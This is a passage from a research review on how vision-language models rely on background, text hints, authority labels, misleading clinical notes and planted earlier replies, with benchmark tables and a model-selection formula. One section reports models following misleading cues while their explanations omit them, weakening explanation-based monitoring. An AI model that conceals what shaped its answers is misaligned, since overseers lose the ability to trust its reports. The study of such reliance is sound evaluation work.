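| Learned weighting | 52.0% | 12.8% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Whole video, mixed data | 46.6% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| Learned weighting, mixed data | 23.9% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 10.1% |

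Removing the background reduced the background error to chance, which is 2% with 50 actions, but lowered accuracy on ordinary clips by 26 points. Learned weighting slightly improved every score. Mixed data had a larger effect on the swapped clips but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by about 3 points. Combining the two lowered accuracy by 28 points. The resulting scores were very close to those of the person-only version, so the network had apparently learned to discard the background.

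The mixed training clips and the test clips both contain pasted people, so some of the improvement could come from training on pasted footage. The last column helps check this because it shows accuracy on clips without pasting. These clips come from Mimetics, a set of 713 videos in which people mime actions without the usual objects or places. Mixed training raised Slow-Only's accuracy on them from 6.9% to 10.2%, or about 24 more clips classified correctly. Some of the benefit therefore carries over to videos without pasting, but accuracy on Mimetics remains low.

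Changing the prompt takes much less compute than retraining. With a neutral question, GPT-4o mini named the person's action in 39.1% of the swapped clips and the action suggested by the background in 51.4%. With an instruction to focus on the person and ignore the surroundings, it named the person's action in 40.9% and the background action in 47.0%. Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 20 prompts, revising them as the scores came in. The best prompt, which included an instruction to ignore where the video takes place, raised the rate for the person's action to 46.7% and lowered the rate for the background action to 41.6%.

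The paper's text reports that the handwritten instruction cut the background error by 4.75 points, but the listed scores give 4.41. The 4.75-point drop came from a version that began each option with "a video of a human", which also lowered accuracy on the person's action by 5.2 points. A lower background error is therefore not always an improvement. The model also followed these instructions rather loosely, still naming the person's action 35.8% of the time when the prompt told it to look only at the background. All the prompt scores come from swapped clips, so the prompts' effect on accuracy for ordinary videos is unknown.

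A more recent fix targets models that write descriptions of videos. Zhu, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Scene Shortcuts*, inserted action clips among unrelated background clips and trained a model to describe only the action. They also rewarded it for attending to the parts of the video most relevant to a correct description. Human raters found that hallucinated actions fell to 19.7%, from 28.8% for a model trained similarly without these changes, and that the share of real actions mentioned rose from 70.2% to 75.6%. But each action clip keeps its own scene, so a kitchen can still help the model predict "cooking" once it has found the right clip. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that prominent objects may still lead the model to invent actions, and that the method is less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of video.

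### Mimes, rendered people and real oddities

Videos of mimed actions can test action recognition without cutting people out of their original footage. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019), in *Mimetics*, found that the leading video networks of the time did poorly on such videos, while models that used body pose were less prone to context bias. In the HAT experiments, classifiers that did better on swapped clips also tended to do better on Mimetics, so the swap scores don't just measure tolerance of pasting flaws.

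The closest video equivalent of the gull on three backgrounds is also a mime test. In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) used motion capture of actors to animate a 3D character. They placed each of 86 mimes on a blank background, a fitting one (a basketball court for a basketball shot) and an unfitting one (a living room). The models chose from four options.

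| | Fitting | Blank | Unfitting | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.6% | 52.3% | 37.2% | 16.3 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.3% | 41.9% | 37.2% | 24.4 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.6% | 39.5% | 32.6% | 29.1 | 6.9 |
| Phi 3.5 | 73.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 44.2 | −2.3 |
| People | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.2% | −1.1 | 0.4 |

People could identify the actions from movement alone, so ambiguous mimes don't explain the models' errors. As with HAT, matching backgrounds usually raise the models' accuracy more than mismatched ones lower it. This is partly a floor effect. Phi 3.5 was close to the 25% chance level on a blank background, so its accuracy could barely fall, while Gemini, which recognised the most mimes, lost the most. The design also limits the loss, because the wrong options were other mimes chosen at random, and a mismatched background such as a living room might not suggest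 any of them. The same models were almost perfect on real footage of the same actions, so testing on that footage alone would not have revealed the problem. All of these models are now old, and their scores provide little evidence about current ones.

Rendering can also put an ordinary action into different places without any cut edges. Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026), in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, rendered identical motions in an autumn park, a grey city plaza and a bright stadium. Five classifiers recognised jogging and cartwheels about equally well in all three, but their accuracy on golf and celebrating varied considerably. In the park, the models also answered "golf" for many other movements, so their high accuracy on golf there may be mostly response bias. The study is mainly about skin tone. Its background comparison was a preliminary check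 with three scenes, and two of the five classifiers were close to chance on the rendered clips. The comparison is good evidence that the effect of background depends on the action, but not of how large the effect is in general.

Real footage of unusual combinations of action and scene needs no editing, but it doesn't provide matched versions. For *MASH-VLM*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 719 videos of actions in unusual places, such as boxing in a library, and 601 of empty scenes. For each action, a model scored only if it said "yes" to the correct description and "no" to a plausible wrong one, so it could not succeed by always saying "yes".

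Bae and colleagues also built a model, MASH-VLM, that processes information about space and time separately. It averaged 57.9% on this test, compared with 41.3% for the next best model, VideoChat2. Its lead came from naming the places (80.3%) and recognising that nothing was happening in the empty scenes (54.9%). On the central task, naming actions in unusual places, it scored 38.4%, below VideoChat2 (42.0%) and another model, ST-LLM (44.4%).

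### Keeping the scene and changing the action

The opposite design keeps the scene and changes the action. A model that relied only on the scene would give the same answer either way. Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026), in *Learning to Deny*, collected real clips with the usual setting and objects for an action but without the action, such as a person beside a piano who isn't playing. Models chose from 11 options, including the missing action and "None". The best model, VideoLLaMA3-7B, scored 96.0% when the action was present and 51.5% when it was absent. Most of the others scored above 90% when it was present and between 20% and 35% when it was absent.

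Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to reliance on context. Another possible cause is a bias against answering "None" when ten other options describe an action. Testing models on clips whose setting suggests none of the ten actions would measure that bias.

*No Place to Hide* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces VidPair-Halluc, a benchmark that controls the scene more tightly by using generated videos. A language model writes a short story with one interchangeable detail, such as whether a woman chooses a dress or folds it. An image model draws the opening picture, an editor changes the detail, and a video model animates both versions. The opening frames of most pairs averaged 0.94 on a standard measure of image similarity, compared with 0.21 for random pairs. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs, though about a third of it tests the order of events, partly by playing videos backwards.

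Huang and colleagues score yes/no questions strictly, giving credit only when a model answers several related questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.3%, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 63.8% and 62.9%. People scored 74.3%. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 scored 80.5% and people 89.2% on a measure that penalizes both missed and false answers. The frontier models of early 2026 had closed much of the gap with people, and newer models have since replaced them.

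Huang and colleagues argue that a nearly constant background lets them trace errors to the foreground. It does rule out a change of scenery as the cause. But the correct answer changes within each pair, as it does in CounterCount, so a wrong answer could mean that the model relied on the room or that it couldn't tell what the woman's hands were doing. The human score suggests that some of the videos are hard for anyone to interpret.

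## Results when the added cue names an answer

A tester can endorse one of the answer options directly, with a mark on the image or a sentence recommending it, instead of changing the background. The image still contains everything needed to answer the question. These cues can have very large effects on a model's answers, but following one means something different from following a background cue.

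Water behind a gull is evidence of what the bird is because gulls usually live near water, whereas a tick beside "landbird" is evidence only if the person who drew it knew the answer. Whether a model should rely on the tick therefore depends on who drew it and how often they are right, which the test may not reveal. A model could also follow a hint as an instruction instead of weighing it as evidence, since people rarely add "the answer is probably C" to a question unless they want the reader to take it into account. A handwritten sticker on an object is a mixed case, because it names an answer but is also part of the photographed scene.

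### Marks and hints on coloured polygons

Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested four fairly small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma3-4B. The questions were about the colours of polygons, colours in altered photographs, and the artistic style or similarity of pictures. They used marks on the image, a text hint or both to point to one option. The cues could be helpful, misleading or in conflict. When they conflicted, either the marks or the text pointed to the right answer and the other pointed to a wrong one.

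On 100 polygon scenes, helpful marks raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 50 to 91, and misleading marks lowered it to 4. With marks and text together, the model got 96 right when both were helpful and 2 when both were misleading.

The marks gave away the answer, so the 41-point gain doesn't show that they helped the model see the colours. A circle around a polygon, by contrast, might help a model find it. If the model copied the marked option in 88% of the scenes and answered the rest as it had without marks, it would get 94% right with helpful marks and 6% right with misleading ones. That is close to the real results and requires no change in the model's vision.

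### Mentioning a cue and resisting it

Developers sometimes read a model's explanation to find out what influenced its answer. A model that mentions the cue in its explanation might seem better able to resist it. To test this, Rahimiakbar and colleagues had a language model label whether each explanation referred to the cue. Rejecting the cue counted as a reference, but only repeating the suggested answer did not. The labels agreed with human judgements in 112 of 113 cases.

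The table compares misleading marks alone with misleading marks plus a text hint for the same wrong answer. It covers only scenes that the model answered correctly without cues. The "unmentioned" rate is the share of all scenes in which the model made a targeted error and its explanation mentioned neither cue.

| Task and model | Scenes | Targeted errors, marks only | Targeted errors, marks and text | Unmentioned, marks only | Unmentioned, marks and text |
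|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL | 50 | 88% | 98% | 80% | 12% |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5 | 48 | 17% | 50% | 4% | 0% |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5 | 33 | 94% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Polygons, Gemma3 | 18 | 83% | 89% | 39% | 61% |
| Photographs, Qwen2.5-VL | 68 | 28% | 84% | 28% | 72–74% |
| Photographs, Qwen3.5 | 45 | 0% | 18% | 0% | 4% |
| Photographs, InternVL3.5 | 41 | 29% | 66% | 29% | 34% |
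| Photographs, Gemma3 | 26 | 31% | 92% | 27% | 88% |

With the text added, Qwen2.5-VL mentioned the cues on polygons much more often but followed them no less often. Targeted errors rose from 88% to 98%, but this is a difference of only five scenes, and the confidence interval includes zero after a correction for all 24 such comparisons in the paper. Unmentioned errors fell from 80% to 12%, a change far too large to raise the same doubt. A tester who counted only unmentioned errors would have concluded that the model had improved.

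An explanation can also mention one cue and omit the other. Qwen2.5-VL made 49 targeted errors with both cues present. Its explanations mentioned only the text in 35 of these and mentioned the marks in 8. The model may have failed to recognise the marks as hints, or recognised them without reporting them. Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not ask it to identify the marks, so their results don't show which of these happened.

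A prompt that told the models to give their visual evidence and mention any cues did not reliably help either. On 40 polygon scenes, it reduced Qwen2.5-VL's unmentioned errors from 6 to 0, but the model still made 39 targeted errors. On 65 photographs, the model's targeted error rate rose from 83% to 95%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, targeted errors rose in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two.

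Another version tested whether the model was following an implied request. The hint came from an earlier annotator and included a warning that it might be wrong, so the model had little reason to treat it as an instruction. Qwen2.5-VL still gave the suggested wrong answer on 43 of 49 scenes, and it mentioned the hint in 38 of those. An implied request therefore seems a poor explanation for this model's errors.

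Small commercial models' results varied widely by task. When both cues were misleading, GPT-6 Luna gave the suggested answer on 0 of the 48 photographs, 12 of the 34 polygons and 19 of the 22 picture comparisons it had solved without cues. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the figures were 2 of 49, 15 of 36 and 19 of 21. The comparisons had only two options, so some of the "solved" ones were probably lucky guesses. GPT-6 Luna's explanations mentioned the cues in none of its 19 errors on the comparisons, while Claude Haiku 5.5's mentioned them in 15 of its 19.

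### Who endorsed the answer

If models treat an endorsement as evidence, its source should affect their answers. *GradeTrap* (Dessai, 2026) tests this by showing a model an image of a worksheet with a question, a student's answer and a card containing a conflicting answer. Only the card's heading changes between versions. In the control version, it reads "Alternative answer". In the others, it attributes the answer to a peer review, a teacher's review or an official answer key. The prompt tells the model to solve the question independently and ignore every answer, comment and mark in the image.

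The 60 questions are invented dilemmas with two defensible answers, so the test measures changes in preference, not accuracy. Dessai first asked each model every question five times without any added answers and kept a question only if at least four replies agreed. All three models had a stable preference on 45 questions. The table shows how often they chose the other answer on those questions.

| Added answers | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | All three |
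|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student gives the model's preferred answer | 0.7% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Student gives the other answer | 4.4% | 3.0% | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Card: alternative answer | 4.4% | 3.7% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| Card: peer review | 2.2% | 5.2% | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| Card: teacher's review | 16.3% | 5.2% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Card: official key | 31.1% | 8.9% | 34.8% | 24.9% |

A student's answer or a peer's review had little effect on the models. Compared with the "Alternative answer" card, a teacher's review added about 7 points and an official key added about 20 (confidence interval 14 to 26). The cards are otherwise identical, so the extra text and its position can't explain the difference.

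These rates are much lower than the targeted errors on the polygons. The models are stronger, but the tests also differ in ways that make models less likely to change their answers. Dessai tells the models not to use the added answers, and requiring four matching replies out of five removes questions on which a model is nearly undecided. Rahimiakbar and colleagues selected scenes based on a single correct answer.

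An official key would normally be a good reason to choose between two defensible answers, but the models in *GradeTrap* erred by using the key after the prompt had told them not to. Dessai also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes followed a wrong authority on questions with objectively correct answers, but gives no rate.

### Misleading notes and misleading X-rays

In a hospital, written context is often worth trusting. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, tested ten vision-language models on 240 chest X-rays, each with one correct finding out of 12 options. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two specialised medical models. For each X-ray, a radiologist chose a plausible wrong finding and prepared several kinds of context to suggest it:

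- The misleading text was a rewritten version of the reason for the X-ray, an earlier report or a preliminary note about the current image.
- The misleading images were an earlier X-ray from a different patient who had the wrong finding, or an arrow on the current X-ray that pointed away from the real problem.

Each kind of context also had a reliable version, which can serve as an approximate matched control. The table gives average results for the X-rays that each model classified correctly without context. A "switch" is a change to any wrong answer.

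| Added context | Switched, misleading version | Switched, reliable version | Difference | Share of misleading switches to the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the X-ray | 45.6% | 31.3% | 14.3 points | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 60.9% | 28.1% | 32.8 points | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 78.1% | 13.3% | 64.8 points | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 35.7% | 29.2% | 6.5 points | 18.0% |
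| Arrow | 61.7% | 42.4% | 19.3 points | 16.5% |

Even reliable context made the models abandon many correct answers. They did so 42.4% of the time when an arrow pointed at the real problem, so most of the switching with a misleading arrow may have little to do with where it points. The differences in the table therefore measure reliance better than the raw switch rates do, but they are still rough. The difference for notes is too large because the reliable note reveals the correct finding. The differences for reports and earlier X-rays are too small because the genuine ones don't always suggest exactly the right finding. The two arrow conditions also cover different sets of X-rays.

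Many of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Without context, accuracy ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%, and random guessing among 12 options gives 8.3%. GPT-5.5 got 73 X-rays right, about 15 of them by luck according to the standard correction for guessing. For the weakest models, nearly all the correct answers could be luck.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for which wrong answers the models switched to. Across all models, 74.6% of the switches caused by misleading text were to the suggested finding, compared with 17.6% of those caused by misleading images. An even spread over the 11 wrong options would have given 9%. The gap between text and images was almost as large excluding the models that scored below 20%.

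Lee and colleagues describe this as a stronger influence from text than from images, but acknowledge that the visual cues may have been less specific. That seems important because a note can name pneumonia, whereas an arrow points to a place and another patient's X-ray has to be interpreted. When the marks on the polygon scenes named an option, they produced targeted errors 88% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL without any text. Writing the same finding on the X-ray and in the note would make the comparison fairer. Text may still have some extra influence. Adding it raised Qwen2.5-VL's targeted errors on photographs from 28% to 84%, but it also gave the model two hints instead of one.

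Following a note can also be sensible. Accurate notes raised the ten models' average accuracy from 24% to 66%. A model that reads X-rays this poorly should rely heavily on a colleague's note if such notes are usually right. That reliance would be much harder to defend in a model that could classify the X-rays well by itself.

How often misleading notes change a model's answer also depends on the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with three prompts on the 73 X-rays it had solved. With the standard prompt, misleading notes made it switch answers 76.7% of the time. Naming the image as the main evidence hardly changed this rate (75.3%), but telling the model to prefer the image whenever the context disagreed reduced it to 41.1%. Some of the switching under the standard prompt may therefore have happened because it was unclear what the user wanted. The third prompt might also make the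 model ignore accurate notes, but the researchers did not test this.

### The same kind of sentence can help or hurt

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, found that false text can lower accuracy in some models and raise it in others. They paired 499 strange AI-generated pictures with sentences describing what someone would normally expect instead of what the pictures showed. Adding the false sentence lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 26.3% to 7.9%, but raised accuracy in the other five models, with gains ranging from 6 points for Qwen3-Thinking to 44 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

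Lai and Huang hypothesize that some models treat the sentence as an instruction or an authority, while others use it as evidence to interpret the picture. Part of the improvement could have a simpler cause, because the prompt with the sentence also told the models to prioritize the image, and the picture-only prompt did not. The same prompt without the sentence would be a better baseline.

Which model wrote the false text also made a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original sentences. When GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. Results based on one model's hints may therefore not generalize to hints from other sources.

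GPT-5.1 answered 84.2% of questions correctly when it described the picture before seeing the false sentence. A second call to the model then received the description, the question and the sentence, and chose an answer. Accuracy was 63.7% with the same two steps when the sentence was visible from the start, so hiding it during the description added 20.5 points. The two-step process itself accounts for much of the improvement over the 7.9% accuracy without it.

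### Hints of sarcasm

Some added words suggest an answer without naming it. In *PragMatch*, Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026) tested this by asking models whether a caption was sarcastic about its image. Each of 1,000 images had a sarcastic caption from social media, a literal description and a mismatched description of a similar image. Only the social media caption should count as sarcastic.

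The researchers removed cues from sarcastic captions and added them to non-sarcastic ones. The cues were words such as "ironic", social media features such as hashtags and "lol", and references to text supposedly in the image. These are closer to natural background cues than a tick beside an option, because people do write this way when being sarcastic. For example, a tag replacing a username appeared in 37.6% of the sarcastic captions.

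The table shows how often four models correctly said that a mismatched caption was not sarcastic, before and after the researchers added a cue.

| Model | No added cue | Word | Style | Supposed writing in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 85.9% | 40.4% | 50.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3% | 78.9% | 88.3% | 76.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 98.0% | 91.0% | 94.7% | 89.8% |
| Idefics2-8B | 96.7% | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.3% |

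Three people judged a sample of 150 edited captions, and at least two of the three thought the correct answer was unchanged for 94% of the captions, so altered meanings can't explain LLaVA's largest drops. However, the supposed writing adds both a hint of sarcasm and a false claim about the image, and the study has no control that adds a similar claim without the hint.

Idefics2 looks the most resistant, but its stability and that of InternVL2.5 are poor evidence that either model understood the captions. Idefics2 recognised only 10.4% of the sarcastic captions and answered "not sarcastic" to nearly all the mismatched ones, yet it called about 61% of the literal descriptions sarcastic. InternVL2.5 recognised 7.7% of the sarcastic captions and answered "not sarcastic" to almost everything, so a cue had to overcome a strong response bias before it could change the model's accuracy.

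LLaVA didn't need the cues to recognise real sarcasm. It recognised 90.2% of the sarcastic captions with removable cues, and still recognised 84% to 86% after the researchers removed the style cues or the references to writing. It recognised only 62.5% of all the sarcastic captions, so captions with these cues seem to be easier for other reasons as well. But adding the cues to an ordinary description could make LLaVA wrongly label it sarcastic, so testing only removal would have missed most of the problem.

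### A model's own earlier answers

An endorsement can also come from the model's own words. In another experiment by Rahimiakbar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL answered questions about 50 photographs with misleading cues, and the researchers supplied the beginning of each reply. The model got 3 right when the reply began with the explanation it had given under the misleading cues, and 30 right when it began with its explanation from the version without cues. It got 38 right when the reply began with just the answer it had given without cues, and it followed that answer all 50 times, including the 12 times it was wrong. When the researchers removed the answer from the better explanation, the model got only 1 right. The improvement evidently came mostly from the named answer, although the edited explanation had also lost much of its useful detail.

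Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, found similar effects in conversations about videos. A user asks something like "Which object in this video am I thinking of?" and then gives true clues one at a time, such as "It collides with something blue." The model replies after each clue, and only its final answer counts. It can see the same 24 frames of the video throughout, so it can always check an earlier guess against them.

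For 3,218 questions, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with a right or wrong answer before asking for the final one. The conversation with no earlier replies is a reasonable neutral version for comparison. The unedited conversation is less suitable because it already contains the model's own wrong guesses.

| Model | Right answer planted | Earlier replies removed | Wrong answer planted | Gain | Loss |
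|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.7% | 50.8% | 15.7% | 41.9 | 35.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.8% | 45.1% | 17.6% | 33.7 | 27.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 70.7% | 52.5% | 23.2% | 18.2 | 29.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 90.5% | 24.8% | 5.9% | 65.7 | 18.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 76.9% | 27.1% | 8.9% | 49.8 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.1% | 53.8% | 46.0% | 5.3 | 7.8 |

As with the polygons, a high score after a planted right answer mostly measures copying. LLaVA-Video reached 90.5% with the planted replies but answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly without them. GPT-4.1 had a much smaller gain and loss, although it was only slightly more accurate than Qwen3-VL in the neutral version. Ability on the task therefore doesn't explain how strongly a model follows its earlier answers.

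In a smaller test of 150 questions, Suresh and colleagues also planted a false observation about the video that did not name an answer. Qwen3-VL scored 44.0% when its earlier replies were just "Noted.", 50.7% with the false observation and 19.3% with an explicit wrong answer. GPT-4.1 followed the same pattern, with 50.0%, 55.3% and 44.0%. For these two models, naming a wrong answer lowered accuracy, but the false observation alone did not. For InternVL3.5-8B, however, the false observation lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 26.7%.

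The models' own earlier replies also made them depend less on the video, even without a planted cue. Suresh and colleagues greyed out either the frames that showed the relevant events or the same number of other frames. When seven models received all the clues at once, greying the relevant frames lowered accuracy by 15.0 points more than greying the others. In a conversation that included the models' own replies, the difference was 5.7 points, and removing those replies raised it to 13.7.

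## Checking whether measured reliance predicts ordinary errors

A photograph inpainted to show a desk with no keyboard differs slightly from a real photograph of one. A model might wrongly report a keyboard in the edited photograph but still do well on ordinary photographs of desks, in which case its measured reliance would poorly predict its everyday errors.

Older research on image classifiers gives a reason to check this. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that resistance to artificial blur is a good predictor of resistance to real blur. But *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared many artificial changes with natural ones and found that no artificial change correlated highly with all the natural ones.

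In October 2026, Mohammad and Younis tested this for vision-language models. Their method, Shift-Reliance Alignment, uses edited photographs to measure reliance, then uses that measurement to predict which model will make the fewest errors on other images.

### From an erased object to a predicted error

For scene cues, the method works as follows:

1. Take 100 labelled photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and erase one kind of object from each by inpainting. The objects that usually accompany it stay, so a desk might lose its keyboard but keep its mouse and monitor.
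2. Measure reliance on the scene as the error on questions about the erased object minus the error on questions about an unrelated absent object, such as a giraffe, in the same edited image.
3. Measure the source error, which is the model's average error on 200 questions where the scene doesn't mislead. Half are about objects that are present in the unedited photographs, and half are the giraffe questions.
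4. Estimate how often the scene misleads in the target images, the ones on which somebody wants to use the model. A separate detector flags questions about suggested objects that seem to be missing, and a labelled sample of 650 to 1,200 items supplies the error rates for correcting its count.

The prediction is then

predicted error = source error + (reliance × share of misleading questions)

If there are several cues, each adds its own product. The candidate models never have to run on the target images.

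*BEAF* (2024) had already tested models by erasing objects, using 1,727 edited images made from 500 COCO photographs. The giraffe question is the matched control, which is needed because editing can leave traces far from the erased object. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) erased one essential part, such as a kettle's spout, from each of 452 photographs. It then trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B to tell edited images from originals. The classifier's AUROC was 0.73 both for the region of the missing part and for a region far from it.

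In Mohammad and Younis's study, placebo edits that filled in only background moved two models' answers by 0.32 to 0.41 in log-odds, while erasing the object moved them by 2.8 to 3.8. Inpainting alone therefore had about a tenth of the effect, although both models were small and might not be typical.

### Two models that change places

Suppose model A has a source error of 6% and a reliance of 36 points, while model B has a source error of 12% and a reliance of 15 points.

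| Share of misleading questions | Predicted error, A | Predicted error, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 24.0% | 19.5% |
| 80% | 34.8% | 24.0% |

Model A is 6 points more accurate than model B when no questions have misleading cues, but its reliance on cues is 21 points higher. The two models are therefore equally accurate when 6/21, or about 29%, of the questions have misleading cues, and A is the better choice only below that share.

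The error rates are invented, but the differences between A and B are roughly those that Mohammad and Younis measured between two real models, InternVL3-14B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Which model is better depends on what people ask. In a sample of questions people had written about photographs, only 6.7% asked about an absent object that the scene suggested, so InternVL3-14B should do better on that sample. Someone checking buildings for missing safety equipment would ask about such objects much more often.

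### Stickers and absent objects

One test of whether reliance carries over uses the SCAM dataset (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a real note with an unrelated word written on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". Each photograph has a clean copy, with the word painted over in the colour of the note, and a third version with the word put back digitally.

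The handwritten and digital words had the same outcome on about 81% of the photographs, averaged over 11 vision-language models. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital words are a good substitute for handwriting. That seems fair for these models, but across 99 CLIP-type models, the digital words lowered accuracy by 36 points on average, compared with 26 for the handwritten ones.

Mohammad and Younis measured how much models relied on text by pasting labels onto COCO photographs. They then checked whether this reliance predicted how much the handwritten words in SCAM increased false "yes" answers to questions such as "Is there a taxi?" They had fixed their predictions before the models answered any SCAM questions.

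Stickers are a staged cue, so a closer test of everyday errors uses unedited photographs and asks about absent objects. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its hardest questions are about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. However, Mohammad and Younis count only 1% to 9% of the questions in POPE's three versions as misleading, so an overall POPE score is a weak measure of reliance on the scene.

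POPE also has many wrong labels. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the labels and found that the object was absent from the image in 9.3% of the questions labelled "yes" and that another 13.8% were ambiguous. Correcting the labels moved InternVL2.5-26B from first to tenth among 17 models and InternVL2.5-78B from twelfth to second.

Mohammad and Younis therefore used 558 questions about unedited COCO photographs, each asking about an absent object that the scene suggested. They also used DASH-B, a harder set of web images. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein built it for *DASH* (2025) by searching a huge web collection for images that made models report an absent object. They kept 1,341 images in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL had reported an object that two people confirmed was absent. Three newer models correctly answered "no" to about 95% to 97% of POPE's questions about absent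 objects, but did so for only 41% to 60% of the DASH-B images.

The table shows how well reliance predicted the ranking of models by false "yes" answers or, for SCAM, by the rise in those answers. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers did not use the nine "held-out" models to design the method.

| Test | Models | Reliance | General tendency to say "yes" | Reliance, with that tendency held fixed |
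|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAM stickers | 30 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| SCAM stickers | 9 held-out | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Unedited COCO photographs | 18 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| DASH-B | 30 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| DASH-B | 9 held-out | 0.80 | 0.98 | −0.03 |

The sticker result is the strongest because its photographs, lettering and objects all differed from those in the measurement, and the models' response bias explains little of the correlation. But the sample is only nine models, six of which share an architecture. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.93 runs from 0.58 to 1.00.

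The COCO result is the most relevant to ordinary errors because nobody edited the photographs or added anything to the scenes. Its weakness is that the researchers had used all 18 models to design the method. The correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.89 when they excluded the edited photographs in which a detector could still find the erased object. If the models had only been reacting to leftover shadows, excluding those photographs should have weakened the correlation.

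On DASH-B, measured reliance does not improve predictions of the held-out models' errors after controlling for their general tendency to say "yes". This may be because many of the images mislead for reasons other than a familiar scene. Some show a typical setting, such as a mountainside where a ptarmigan might live, but others show something that looks like the object or is associated with its name. One model reported a leopard in pictures of beads, possibly because "leopard beads" exist.

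*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) kept the photographs and changed the questions, replacing the object in each of 50 easy POPE questions with one for which the scene was misleading. The correct answer stayed the same. For example, a question about a baseball bat on a baseball field became one about a vehicle. The scores of four models, including GPT-5, fell from between 96 and 100 to about 60 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and invented objects. Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain the drop because the images are identical. But the new questions ask about different objects, and a vehicle in the background may be harder to see than a bat. Erasing an object and then asking about it avoids part of this problem because there is no object left to overlook.

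### Choosing a model for new images

Mohammad and Younis next tested whether they could choose a better model with the formula than with source error alone. They fixed the method, the 21 candidate models and the predictions before downloading the new images. The test questions came from two other photograph collections, Objects365 and OpenImages, and 80% of the questions were misleading.

Selecting by source error alone always gave InternVL3-14B, and selecting by the full formula always gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Using the full formula reduced the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%, a drop of 11.6 points (confidence interval 9.7 to 13.6). This is close to the reduction implied by the measured differences between the two models, 0.80 × 21 − 6 = 10.8 points.

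The same formula failed on new COCO photographs, even though the images used to measure reliance also came from COCO. The researchers had predicted a clear improvement there too, but the two choices had nearly equal errors of 6.4% and 6.6%.

The cause seems to be that COCO's misleading questions are easy. All 21 models answered about 70% of them correctly, compared with 31% on OpenImages and 35% to 41% on Objects365. The formula implies that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate on misleading questions should be 15 points lower than InternVL3-14B's. It was 15 to 17 points lower on the other two collections but only 3 to 5 points lower on COCO. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate was also 15 to 18 points higher on questions about objects that were present in COCO images. There are four misleading questions for every question about a present object, so the two differences cancel out.

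The average predicted error on the new COCO images was 35.2%, but the models' actual error was 7.7%. Measured reliance is therefore more useful for ranking models than for predicting how many mistakes they will make. Scenes that suggest an absent keyboard may cause many errors in one collection and hardly any in another, but the formula treats them as equally misleading in both.

The successful result is also narrow, because all eight test sets of 200 questions compare the same two models. A much simpler rule, choosing the model with the lowest rate of false "yes" answers on POPE's hardest version, would also have picked Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The formula's advantage is that it can choose different models for different test sets. Across 78 test sets, many with few misleading questions, its chosen model averaged 2.2 points more error than the best one available, compared with 4.4 points for always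 using Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

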